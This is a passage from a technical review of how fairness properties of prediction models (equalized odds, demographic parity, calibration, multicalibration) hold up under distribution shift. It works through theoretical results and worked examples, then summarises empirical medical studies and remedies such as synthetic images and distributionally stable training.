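| The inputs, but not the risk at given inputs (covariate shift) | Same | May change | May change |
| How common the outcome is within a group, but not the inputs of people with a given outcome | May change | May change | Same |
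| The risk at given inputs, but not the inputs (concept shift) | May change | Same | May change |
| How the outcome shows up in the inputs, as with a new scanner | May change | May change | May change |

Demographic parity survives a concept shift because it measures only how often the model flags people in each group, regardless of whether the flags are correct. If a vaccine makes everyone's old risk score far too high, the model still flags the same people, so the share flagged in each group stays the same even though most of the warnings are now wrong.

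### When the outcome becomes more common in one group

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Amir Asiaee and Kaveh Aryan study a shift in which prevalence, the share of people who have the outcome, changes by different amounts in different groups. A disease might spread in one community but not another, or a recession might raise loan defaults mostly among young borrowers. They assume that within each group, people with the same outcome look the same as before. In the disease example, more people are ill, but they are no different from the people who were ill earlier.

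Under that assumption, they prove that each group's true positive rate and false positive rate stay the same for a fixed model, and so does any gap in equalized odds. The inputs of a group's ill members have the same distribution as before, and the model's score is a fixed function of the input and the group. The same share of ill members therefore scores above the cut-off, so the true positive rate is unchanged. The same argument applied to the group's healthy members shows that the false positive rate is also unchanged.

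Other measures mix ill and healthy people together, so they move:

share flagged = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

share of flags that are correct = prevalence × true positive rate / share flagged

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in some group, and the group's prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. For every 1,000 people:

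| | 10% ill | 30% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Ill, not flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 630 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 17% | 31% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 77% |
| Error rate | 11% | 13% |

If a second group starts out identical and its prevalence stays at 10%, the model still satisfies equalized odds. But in the first group, the share of people it flags is now 14 percentage points higher, its flags are far more likely to be correct, and its overall error rate is 2 points higher. Two auditors using different metrics at the same hospital could therefore disagree about whether anything had changed.

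The share of flags that are correct is most sensitive to prevalence when the outcome is rare. With the same two rates, an increase in prevalence from 1% to 5% raises that share from 7% to 30%, while an increase from 30% to 34% raises it only from 77% to 80%.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that demographic parity can't generally hold both before and after such a shift. The share flagged rises in a straight line with prevalence, and the slope is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For two groups to have equal shares flagged at both times, their lines have to rise by the same amount:

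change in group 1's prevalence × group 1's slope = change in group 2's prevalence × group 2's slope

That would be a coincidence, unless the model is no better than guessing and both slopes are zero. (A remark in the paper suggests it is enough for prevalence to change by the same ratio in each group. But if it doubles from 10% to 20% in one group and from 20% to 40% in the other, the equation holds only when the first slope is twice the second.)

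The shift also breaks calibration within groups. In the example, someone to whom the model gives a risk of 30% now has a risk of about 62%, because illness has become much more common in that person's group. The clinic can correct this by multiplying the model's predicted odds of illness in that group by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones, here 3.86. If it then keeps flagging everyone above the same risk, it will flag a larger share of both the ill and the healthy people in that group. Neither rate rises in the other group, so the equalized odds that had survived the shift no longer hold. The guarantee therefore applies only if the clinic leaves its model unchanged, and those who want one cut-off on true risk would say that the clinic should correct it.

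One useful consequence is that the clinic can estimate its new error rate without waiting for outcomes. It knows both rates from the source data and can count how many people the model flags at the new site. If that is 31%, then

prevalence = (31% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 30%

and the error rate must be 13%. The weakness is that the clinic has assumed the very thing it would most like to check. If prevalence had stayed at 10% and a new scanner had raised the false positive rate to about 26%, the model would also flag 31%, and the clinic would report an epidemic instead of a fault.

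Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to reset each group's cut-off so that the model meets demographic parity in the target. In a simulation, this reduced the difference in shares flagged from 10.6 points to 2.0 and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 81.0%. It also raised the equalized odds gap, the sum of the gaps in the two rates, from 2.9 points to about 15. On census income data, they created the shift by resampling people so that the assumption held. Their experiments therefore confirm the algebra but don't show that changes in prevalence in real populations satisfy the assumption.

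### How far can a gap grow?

When a fairness property isn't guaranteed to carry over, it may still be useful to know how large the gap between groups could become. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Yatong Chen, Reilly Raab and colleagues assume that the developer can't predict the shift but can say how large it might be. They work out the largest gap that any shift of that size could cause.

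Their simplest bound concerns demographic parity. It assumes a yes-or-no outcome, a model that doesn't change, and a label shift within each group, which is the same assumption as Asiaee and Aryan's. If prevalence changes by at most B₁ in one group and B₂ in the other, then

target gap ≤ source gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where TPR and FPR are each group's true and false positive rates. The bound follows from the straight lines above, since a group's share flagged can't move by more than the change in prevalence times the slope.

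Suppose two groups each have a prevalence of 10%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and neither prevalence will move by more than 5 points. The gap in flag rates starts at zero and can't exceed 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 7 points. It reaches 7 points if prevalence rises to 15% in one group and falls to 5% in the other, when the model flags 20.5% and 13.5%. If prevalence rises by 5 points in both groups, there is no gap. The bound doesn't depend on the direction of the shifts, so it is often too high when the groups move together, as they would in a national recession.

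The guarantee is weaker for a more accurate model. With rates of 95% and 2%, the limit is 9.3 points instead of 7. Chen and colleagues call this a trade-off between accuracy and the transfer of fairness, but the trade-off exists only if the goal is demographic parity, which even a perfect model fails when prevalence differs between groups.

There is a similar bound for covariate shift. For every set of inputs, let ω be how many times as common those inputs are in the target as in the source, within a group. The group's share flagged can then change by at most

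√(share flagged × share not flagged × variance of ω)

This limit can be quite loose. Suppose the model flags 20% of a group, and inputs from one half of the group become 1.5 times as common while inputs from the other half become 0.5 times as common. The variance of ω is 0.25, so the limit is 20 points. But even if everyone the model flags is in the growing half, the share flagged rises by only 10 points, from 20% to 30%.

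Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with American census records on about 1.6 million people from 2014 to 2018. Their models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 from ten facts such as age, education and occupation, with separate cut-offs for women and men. They first used a statistical test to find what had shifted. Between states in the same year, the inputs shifted much more than the outcome, and race shifted the most. Within a state over time, the outcome shifted more than any input, so they treated the change over the four years as a label shift.

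They then trained models on a state's 2014 data, tried many pairs of cut-offs, and applied the models to the same state's 2018 data. The label-shift bound was higher than the actual change in the demographic parity gap, as a bound should be, and of the same order of magnitude. For models moved from one state to another, the covariate-shift bound was useful only for some of the cut-offs.

The result over time is encouraging because the assumption can't have been exactly true. After four years of rising wages, people who earn more than $50,000 no longer have quite the same mix of jobs. But the guarantee depends on an accurate figure for how much prevalence changed, which a census researcher can look up but a developer in 2014 would have had to guess.

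### Calibration for many overlapping groups

People who want the best achievable prediction for every group care more about whether a predicted risk of 30% is still accurate after deployment than about equal error rates. Under covariate shift, the risk for given inputs doesn't change, so accurate estimates stay accurate. Equalized odds can still fail, because a group's error rates depend on its mix of inputs. If a group goes from having only clear scans to having half of them blurred, its false positive rate could rise from 10% to 25% even when every risk estimate is exact.

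Real models aren't exact, though, and a model that is right on average in the source can be wrong on average in the target. Multicalibration can guard against this by requiring the model to be calibrated both overall and in each of a large family of overlapping subgroups, such as women, people over 75, smokers, and women over 75 who smoke. A model that returned everyone's true risk would meet this requirement for any family of subgroups, so the requirement never conflicts with the best possible predictor.

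Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), use a weaker version, also known as multiaccuracy. For every function c in the family, it requires

|average of c(X) × (Y − p(X))| ≤ α

where X is a person's inputs, Y is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 otherwise, p(X) is the predicted risk, and α is a small tolerance. If c is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the left side is the subgroup's share of the population times the difference between its actual and predicted rates. The function c can also take other values, which weight some people more than others.

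An algorithm can turn an ordinary model into one that meets the requirement:

1. Calculate each person's error, Y − p(X), on labelled source data.
2. Search the family for a function c that correlates with the errors, for instance by regression.
3. If the correlation is above the tolerance, adjust the predictions to reduce it.
4. Repeat until no function in the family gives a violation larger than α.

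This matters for distribution shift because a new population is, mathematically, a weighted version of the old one. Let w(x) be how many times as common inputs x are in the target as in the source. Under covariate shift,

target's average outcome = source average of w(X) × Y

target's average prediction = source average of w(X) × p(X)

The difference between them is the source average of w(X) × (Y − p(X)). If w is in the family, this difference is already smaller than α, even though no target data were used. A subgroup is an extreme case, a target in which everyone outside the subgroup has a weight of zero.

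The family therefore has to contain the function that reweights the source into the target, or something close to it. Suppose a model gives these risks:

| | Share of source | True risk | Predicted risk | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger non-smokers | 25% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Younger smokers | 25% | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Older non-smokers | 25% | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Older smokers | 25% | 50% | 45% | 70% |

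In the source, the model's average prediction is right for younger people, older people, smokers and non-smokers. It would also be right in a target where everyone is older and half of them smoke. But the actual target is mostly older smokers, and there the model predicts that 37% will be ill when the true figure is 40%. The weights for this target are 2.8 for older smokers and 0.4 for everybody else, and no combination of separate terms for "older" and "smoker" can produce them. If the family of groups had included older smokers, the algorithm would have corrected the model using the source data.

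Analysts usually estimate an average in a new population by propensity score reweighting. They fit a model of how likely a person with given inputs is to come from the target rather than the source, and use it to weight the source data. Each target requires a new model. Kim and colleagues prove that a single multiaccurate predictor does nearly as well as reweighting for every target. The extra error is at most α plus a term for how badly the chosen type of reweighting model fits the true shift. *HappyMap* (2023) restates the result and extends the approach from averages to prediction and to measures of uncertainty.

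Kim and colleagues tested this on two American health surveys linked to death records. In the source survey, which had 20,050 adults and over-represented older people, 27.7% died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the target survey. These are the errors of four estimates of the target's death rate, in percentage points:

| | Actual death rate | Source average | Reweighting | Ordinary model | Multicalibrated model |
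|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | +10.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| White | 18.7% | +18.6 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Black | 18.9% | +4.1 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | +8.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | +1.6 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | +4.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |

The multicalibrated model beat the ordinary one in 11 of the 12 subgroups without using target data in training. But it overestimated the death rate for people aged 18 to 24 by almost 80%, while simple reweighting was nearly exact. Fitting a separate reweighting model for each subgroup also worked about as well or better for white, Black and Hispanic people, though it required new data and a new model each time.

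The choice of family seemed to matter more in a second experiment, which estimated turnout in the 2014 midterm elections from 31,319 online interviews, for artificial targets that differed increasingly from the source. The algorithm's errors stayed low when it searched for violations with linear regression. When it searched with decision trees, it did well if a decision tree had generated the shift but made considerable errors if a logistic model had. A developer who doesn't know the target therefore can't tell which search to use.

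The theorem also requires the source to include every kind of person found in the target. If the branch treats children and the old clinic never did, no weighting of the old clinic's patients can make them match the branch's. The theorem is about averages, so it does not guarantee equal error rates. A hospital could correctly predict how many of its older patients will be ill while ranking those patients badly by risk.

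*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the guarantee by proving that multicalibration carries over under covariate shift, so the property a developer checked in the source also holds in the target. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that when the risk at given inputs also changes, the family has to include joint functions of the inputs and the outcome, covering the ratio between each target's data and the source data. No simple relabelling of the model's scores could then improve them much in any of those targets. But to choose such a family, a developer has to anticipate how the disease itself might change, which is much harder than listing groups of patients.

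### Finding out what changed

Each of these guarantees depends on knowing the kind of shift, and comparing one variable at a time can mislead. At the first clinic, overall illness rose from 30.6% to 37% when the older group's share rose from a tenth to half, although age was the only thing that had changed. Schrouff and colleagues propose a test that separates a direct change in a variable from one that merely follows from its causes:

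1. Draw a causal graph of the task. In a diagnosis task, age may affect both the disease and the image, and the disease affects the image.
2. Pick a variable, such as illness, and list its direct causes, here age.
3. Split the source data and the target data in two, keeping one part of each for estimating weights and the other for the test.
4. Train a classifier to tell from the causes alone whether a record comes from the source or the target. Weight each record by the inverse of the probability of the population it came from, so that the causes have the same distribution in both.
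5. Compare the weighted averages of the variable in the source and the target with a t-test.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on many random resamples and combine the results into one p-value. A small p-value means that the shift affects the variable directly.
7. Do the same for every other variable in the graph.

A variable without causes, such as age, needs no weights. An image has far too many pixels to test one by one, so the test uses the output of a model that predicts the disease from the image.

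In the clinic example, the weights could make older patients half of each site's records. The weighted rate of illness is then 37% at both sites, so the rise in illness came entirely from age, and both fairness gaps should carry over. If 55% of the branch's older patients were ill, instead of 45%, its weighted rate would be 42%. Illness would then have changed directly, not just through age, and only the equalized odds gap should carry over, provided that the images passed their own test.

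To check the method, Schrouff and colleagues compared random samples from one collection of skin photographs. At the usual 5% threshold, the test wrongly detected a change in illness 2% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the condition, which is reasonably close to the expected 5%. When they then removed some of the younger patients with acne, the test correctly detected changes in age and acne, but none in the images.

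A further check is less reassuring than they suggest. They shuffled the diagnoses at random, and the test detected a change in 19 of 27 conditions but none in the images. They count this as correct because they hadn't altered any image. But after the shuffle, the photographs labelled "acne" were no longer photographs of acne, and the test did not detect that the images recorded under a given diagnosis had changed. This can happen because the test compares averages, so a change for one diagnosis can cancel out a change for another.

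A positive result from the test is much more informative than a negative one. Schrouff and colleagues say the test should be used to flag problems, not to certify stability, because a small sample may not reveal a real change. The test also depends on a correct causal graph, and it can't detect changes in anything the records leave out, such as poverty.

The full test also needs outcomes from the target. A hospital that has them can measure its group gaps directly and see without the test that fairness has failed. The test identifies a reason for the failure, which gives the hospital some idea of whether to collect new data, correct the scores or replace the model.

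### Several changes at once

Most of the proofs in this section allow only one thing to change. Schrouff and colleagues describe how a real event can easily change several. A new device may take different pictures, and its availability may also vary with patients' group and health, so the images, the groups' shares and the prevalence of disease all change together. They found several direct changes at once in both medical applications they tested, one on skin conditions and one on intensive care.

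Chen and colleagues note that a developer can't combine their bounds for covariate shift and label shift without knowing what the population looked like between the two shifts. For example, the label-shift bound uses each group's true and false positive rates from the source, but a covariate shift may already have changed those rates.

Research on remedies has also concentrated on single shifts. Of the 26 methods for fairness under distribution shift listed in a table in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, 19 address only one kind of shift, and 11 of those address covariate shift. The other seven include Chen and colleagues' bounds, so seven overstates the number of remedies that address more than one kind.

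One proposed remedy is to train only on inputs that meet the conditions for transfer. Schrouff and colleagues use simple causal graphs to work out which inputs would remain. In a diagnosis task where only the groups' shares of the population change, the developer can keep every input except the group. If only the images change, as with a new scanner, only the group is left, so the model would have to diagnose patients from their age and sex. If several things change at once, no inputs are left, and the model gives everyone the same prediction. This satisfies equalized odds in any population but is useless for diagnosis.

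## What happened to group gaps when models met new populations

Few proofs about whether fairness transfers cover several changes at once, so researchers have run trained models on data from new populations and measured the group gaps again. Many of these tests are medical, because hospitals in several countries have released records and images along with patients' age and sex, and sometimes their race. The tests use stored data, so they show what a model would have predicted for the new patients, but not whether its predictions made anyone's care better or worse.

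### Two medical models from 2022

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff and colleagues tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states, then tested it on 1,924 other cases from that service and 1,843 from Colombia. The model chooses among 26 conditions and "other", and is counted correct if the right answer is among its top three. On the American test cases, it did about equally well for both sexes and every age group, and its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On the Colombian cases, the largest gap between age groups was 12.86 points.

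The Colombian patients were a little older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. They also had a different mix of conditions. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were less common than in the American data, and actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage, was more common. The number of photographs per case differed too. For one type of skin growth in the same group of women, a typical American case had three and a typical Colombian case had five. Because so many things changed at once, the comparison can't show which change hurt performance most.

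The exact size of the Colombian gap is uncertain because only 128 of the Colombian cases were women over 65. If there were about as many men of that age, and the model was right about 80% of the time, its accuracy for the over-65s would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Schrouff and colleagues tested ten copies of the model, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run, but all ten were tested on the same patients. Even so, the gap's rise from 1 point to almost 13 is too large for chance alone to explain.

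They also moved a model within one Boston hospital, from the general intensive care units (17,641 patients) to two units for heart patients (10,442 patients), using records from 2001 to 2012. The model uses a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will last more than three days. The gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the under-served in the general units and among the over-served in the heart units. The gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7.

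The researchers then tried to fix the age gap before moving the model, by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but in the heart units it raised the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16. This kind of correction changes each age group's predictions by an amount that suits the source population. If a group is under-served there but over-served in the new population, a correction in its favour can widen the gap in the new population.

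### 3,456 chest X-ray models

Two models can show that fairness sometimes fails to carry over, but not how often. In their 2024 study of X-ray models moved to new hospitals, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models, each to detect one of four findings: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or no disease. For each finding, they compared patients by age, race, sex, and race and sex together. They used six training methods, including group DRO, with 12 settings per method and three random starting points per setting (4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456).

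All of these models were trained on images taken at one Boston hospital, then tested on a combination of five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The group gap was the difference between groups in how often a model missed illness, either by labelling an ill patient healthy or by overlooking the patient's particular disease.

Standard models, tested on the same population they were trained on, missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. Some fairness methods closed this gap while keeping about the same AUC.

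Yang and colleagues then checked whether the models that did best in Boston also did best elsewhere. Models with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere in all 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient grouping, but the group gap was less consistent. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by race and sex together, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

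In the other eight combinations, a small gap in the original population was a reasonable guide to a small gap in the new one. But even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that the gaps stayed the same size, because the correlation would still be 1 if every model's gap doubled.

Yang and colleagues trained one model at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no disease, then moved it to Boston. A false positive was an ill patient whom the model called healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. More work on equalizing the rates at Stanford could not have prevented this, because they were already almost equal there.

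The results on race are the least certain. Of the six collections, only those from Boston and Stanford included patients' race, so all the study's findings on race outside Boston come from the Stanford hospital, where 5.4% of the images were of Black patients.

### An opioid model among veterans

In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, which they define as a new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. They applied the model, built from the records of 41,929 Stanford patients, to 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US armed forces. Prolonged use was more than twice as common among the veterans (34.3%) as among the Stanford patients (14.7%).

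The AUC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among veterans. At Stanford the researchers found no significant differences between groups, but among veterans they found several:

| Veterans compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 0.68 and 0.70 |
| With and without depression | 0.68 and 0.69 |
| Severe and mild other illness | 0.69 and 0.71 |
| With and without earlier opioid use | 0.63 and 0.68 |

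Most of these gaps are small, and some may already have existed at Stanford. The Stanford test had only 8,301 patients, too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.01 or 0.02. With almost 400,000 patients, even a difference of 0.01 is statistically significant.

The larger gap, between veterans with and without earlier opioid use, is also hard to interpret. Earlier use strongly predicts later use, but it can't help the model rank patients who all have it or all lack it. This is probably why the AUC was lower in each group than among veterans as a whole.

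The errors in the predicted risks are more worrying. Among veterans who had used opioids before, the model's predictions were too low for patients it gave a risk below 60%. A hospital that offered extra help to everyone above some cut-off would therefore have missed people it meant to include from the group where prolonged use was most common.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which credits a model for each patient it flags correctly and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty depends on the cut-off, the risk above which a patient is flagged. At a cut-off of 20%, a doctor accepts four false alarms for every correct flag, so each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct flag. At Stanford, the model did better than flagging everyone or no one at cut-offs between 10% and 50%. Among veterans, the range was 20% to 60%, so a hospital that kept a cut-off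 of 15% would have done at least as well by flagging everyone. For veterans with earlier opioid use, the benefit was smaller and started at higher cut-offs.

Retraining the model on veterans' records raised the AUC to 0.82 but didn't remove the gaps by earlier opioid use and other illness. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had wider gaps by sex and obesity than the original algorithm and narrower gaps by depression and ethnicity. It didn't remove the gap by earlier opioid use either. The researchers suggest training separate models for patients with and without earlier use.

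### Gaps that held steady or closed

Other models have kept similar performance across groups. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (Jiang, Bennett and Colditz, 2025) tested a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her current and earlier mammograms. Among 206,929 women in British Columbia's screening programme, the model's AUC for predicting cancer within five years was consistent across racial and ethnic groups.

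*An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes a model that uses chest scans to find patients whose hearts pump too little blood. At a second institution, on 8,110 scans, its AUC was 0.762, and the differences between groups resembled those at the first. It did best for men and for people aged 65 and over. The groups with lower scores in the first test had lower scores again, so the stable pattern isn't necessarily fair. Both results are AUCs, which can stay equal across groups while rates of missed illness diverge at the cut-off a clinic uses.

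The most detailed evidence of stable and shrinking gaps comes from a single health system followed over time. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on veterans' operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on 1,567,321 further operations.

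All three models became less accurate, but the gaps followed no single pattern. The model for unexpected returns to hospital got worse for both Black and white patients, and the gaps between them stayed roughly the same. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and the gap widened. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models.

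In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed even though the accuracy gap widened. The calibration gap narrowed because predicted risks became less reliable for men while staying about as reliable for women, an unintended case of levelling down. An auditor who tracked only that gap would have recorded an improvement.

Davis and colleagues also kept a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its overall calibration deteriorated. Over the ten years, they recalibrated the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for returns to hospital six times. Recalibration brought the gap in accuracy between the sexes back to near its original size for returns to hospital, reduced its growth for deaths and didn't change it for pneumonia. It also made the pneumonia model's predicted risks more reliable for both sexes, but more so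 for men, which reopened the calibration gap.

These trends are tentative because women had only 9% of the operations, which makes their quarterly figures noisy, and because the researchers tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests. They also used one cut-off for everyone although complications were less common in women, so some gap in accuracy was likely from the start. But the study followed the models long enough to show that a gap can widen on one measure while narrowing on another, which a single test at a new hospital would miss.

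Few developers check whether group gaps grow in new populations, so it is hard to say how often they do. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models for ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Only 27 of them tested the model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 compared groups of patients, so at most 11 could have measured what happened to a group gap at a new centre. Five of those 11 found a significant gap of more than 5 points.

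### Removing demographic information

A chest X-ray model that looks for enlarged hearts might use signs of old age as a shortcut, which may fail at a hospital where age and heart disease are related differently. Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal representations contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups in the population they were trained on. For age and the "no disease" label, the correlation was 0.82.

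They then asked how a developer who has only home data should choose a model. They kept the models whose AUC was close to the best and compared eight ways of choosing among them, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and patient grouping. The benchmark was the model with the smallest gap on the outside data, which a developer can't identify in advance. On average, choosing the model with the least demographic information came closer to this benchmark than choosing the model with the smallest gap at home.

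Yang and colleagues give a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for this difference, but it exaggerates the strength of the evidence. They calculated it by comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results, and a researcher can make such a p-value as small as they like by drawing more resamples. The evidence itself is 42 comparisons, many of which share the same images and models. The finding is a useful rule for choosing between models of similar accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital.

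Of the six training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap on new populations. It trains one network to detect disease and a second to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal representation. It also trains the first network to make that prediction fail. DANN requires the group of every patient in the training data but no information about the new population.

Removing demographic information isn't always desirable, because the best possible predictor sometimes needs it. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex directly affects risk.

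Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried a method that doesn't need group labels. They rotated, stretched, shrank and warped 194,359 chest X-rays at random, so that a model would have more trouble learning fixed visual signs of a patient's group. These are the average gaps in error rate over ten diagnoses:

| Groups compared | Ordinary images | Distorted images | Reduction |
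|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points | 5% |
| Age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points | 14% |
| Sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | 22% |

The improvements are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, and the explanation doesn't fit all of them. Distortion made it harder for a network to recognise patients' race and age but had little effect on recognising sex (AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.986). Yet the gap between the sexes shrank the most in relative terms. Something other than the loss of demographic information must have contributed, or the difference was partly chance.

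A hospital can also use distortion without retraining its model, by averaging the model's predictions for 12 distorted copies of each X-ray. This reduced the racial gap to 4.7 points, a larger reduction than from training on distorted images. However, these figures come from new patients in the source population, so they don't show that the gaps would stay smaller at another hospital.

### Adding synthetic or real cases

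A developer who has few images from a group could also try to produce more. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, did this with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the image generator on all available images, including those without a diagnosis.
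2. Generate images with a chosen diagnosis, and often a chosen group or hospital. Draw equally from each group, but keep each disease as common as it is in the real data.
3. Train the diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

They tested it on three tasks. All the improvements below are relative to a standard model without synthetic images:

| Task | Source | Target | Target images the generator saw | Result on the target |
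|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue samples | Three hospitals | Another hospital | None | Accuracy 48.5% higher |
| Five findings in chest X-rays | Stanford | NIH | None | AUC 5.2% higher, gap between the sexes 44.6% smaller |
| Skin conditions | Hawaii and California | Australia | Images without diagnoses | 63.5% better at detecting high-risk conditions, gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller |

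The chest X-ray result is the best evidence that synthetic images can help in an unfamiliar population, because the generator was trained on no data from that population. But the two hospitals' labels came from different procedures, so labelling differences may account for part of the gap there.

The hospitals stained their tissue samples differently, and a much simpler method, randomly changing the colours of the real images, achieved most of the gain in accuracy. Adding synthetic images improved on that by only 3.2%. The test had just one final target hospital, so it couldn't measure a gap between new hospitals.

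The skin result is the most dramatic, but it depends on two favourable conditions. Ktena and colleagues deliberately removed training cases until one sex had at most 100, which left a lot of room for improvement. They also gave the generator unlabelled images from Australia. A developer could do the same only after learning where the model would be used and collecting images from there, although doctors would not need to diagnose them.

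A generator trained on few images of a group may also depict a disease in that group too narrowly or incorrectly, and the diagnostic model would then learn those errors. Ktena and colleagues present synthetic images as a supplement to collecting real ones and recommend testing on real images from outside the source population.

Adding real cases from other hospitals avoids the problem of invented disease but can bring distribution shift into the training data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with 12 American hospitals, training models on 1,000 of each hospital's own intensive care patients and then adding up to 1,000 from another hospital. At one hospital, extra data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but reduced it for patients in the "other" ethnic category.

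The study tested possible rules for predicting which extra data would help a group. Neither a higher proportion of the group in the training data nor a larger number of added patients from that group reliably improved the model's accuracy for it, and neither did choosing a hospital whose patients in the group resembled those at the target hospital. But each test used only 400 patients, so a group that made up a tenth of them had 40 members, and one patient changed the group's accuracy by 2.5 points. Averaging over five runs reduces this noise, but the study could still have missed a modest benefit.

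What did track a group's accuracy was the difference between the share of its members whom the model flagged and the share who had the outcome. Part of this relation is arithmetic:

error rate ≥ |share flagged − share with the outcome|

If a model flags 10% of a group but 30% of the group have the outcome, at least 20% of its predictions for that group are wrong. Adding training data from a hospital where the outcome is much rarer can therefore worsen predictions for a group, even if the patients look similar. Tan and colleagues found that combining extra data with recalibration worked better than either alone. Recalibration requires known outcomes for patients at the hospital that will use the model, whereas Ktena and colleagues needed at most unlabelled images.

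### Training for any mix of groups

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose a method for developers who don't know the make-up of the target population. They call it STABLE, and its main version aims at demographic parity. Suppose a model flags 80% of one group and 40% of another. If π is the second group's share of the population, then

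overall share flagged = 80% − π × 40%

The overall share flagged can therefore range from 40% to 80%, depending on the mix of groups. The largest possible change, 40 points, equals the demographic parity gap, so a model with no such gap flags the same share whatever the mix.

STABLE also tries to keep the overall share flagged near a chosen level t. It trains 30 simple models, each on the same data reweighted to a different mix of groups, and adds a few others to widen the choice. It then looks for the weighted average of these models that has the lowest estimated error while meeting this limit:

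average over many mixes of (share flagged − t)² ≤ δ

where δ sets how much variation the developer will accept.

Taturyan and colleagues trained models on 80,000 Californians to predict income, then tested them in 11 other states where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. They set t to the average prediction of an ordinary model in California. The table shows the average accuracy and average racial gap in the share flagged across the 11 states, and how far the share flagged was from t in the worst state:

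| Method | Accuracy | Racial gap | Distance from t, worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Ordinary training with a limit on the gap | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjusting predictions after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |

Shifty is an earlier method for populations whose mix of groups may change, and it can return no model if it finds no acceptable one. It had by far the smallest racial gap, but its low accuracy and large distance from t suggest that it made the same prediction for almost everyone. STABLE's gap was less than half that of ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy. In a version that aimed for equal true positive rates, STABLE cut the gap from 8.1 points to 2.2.

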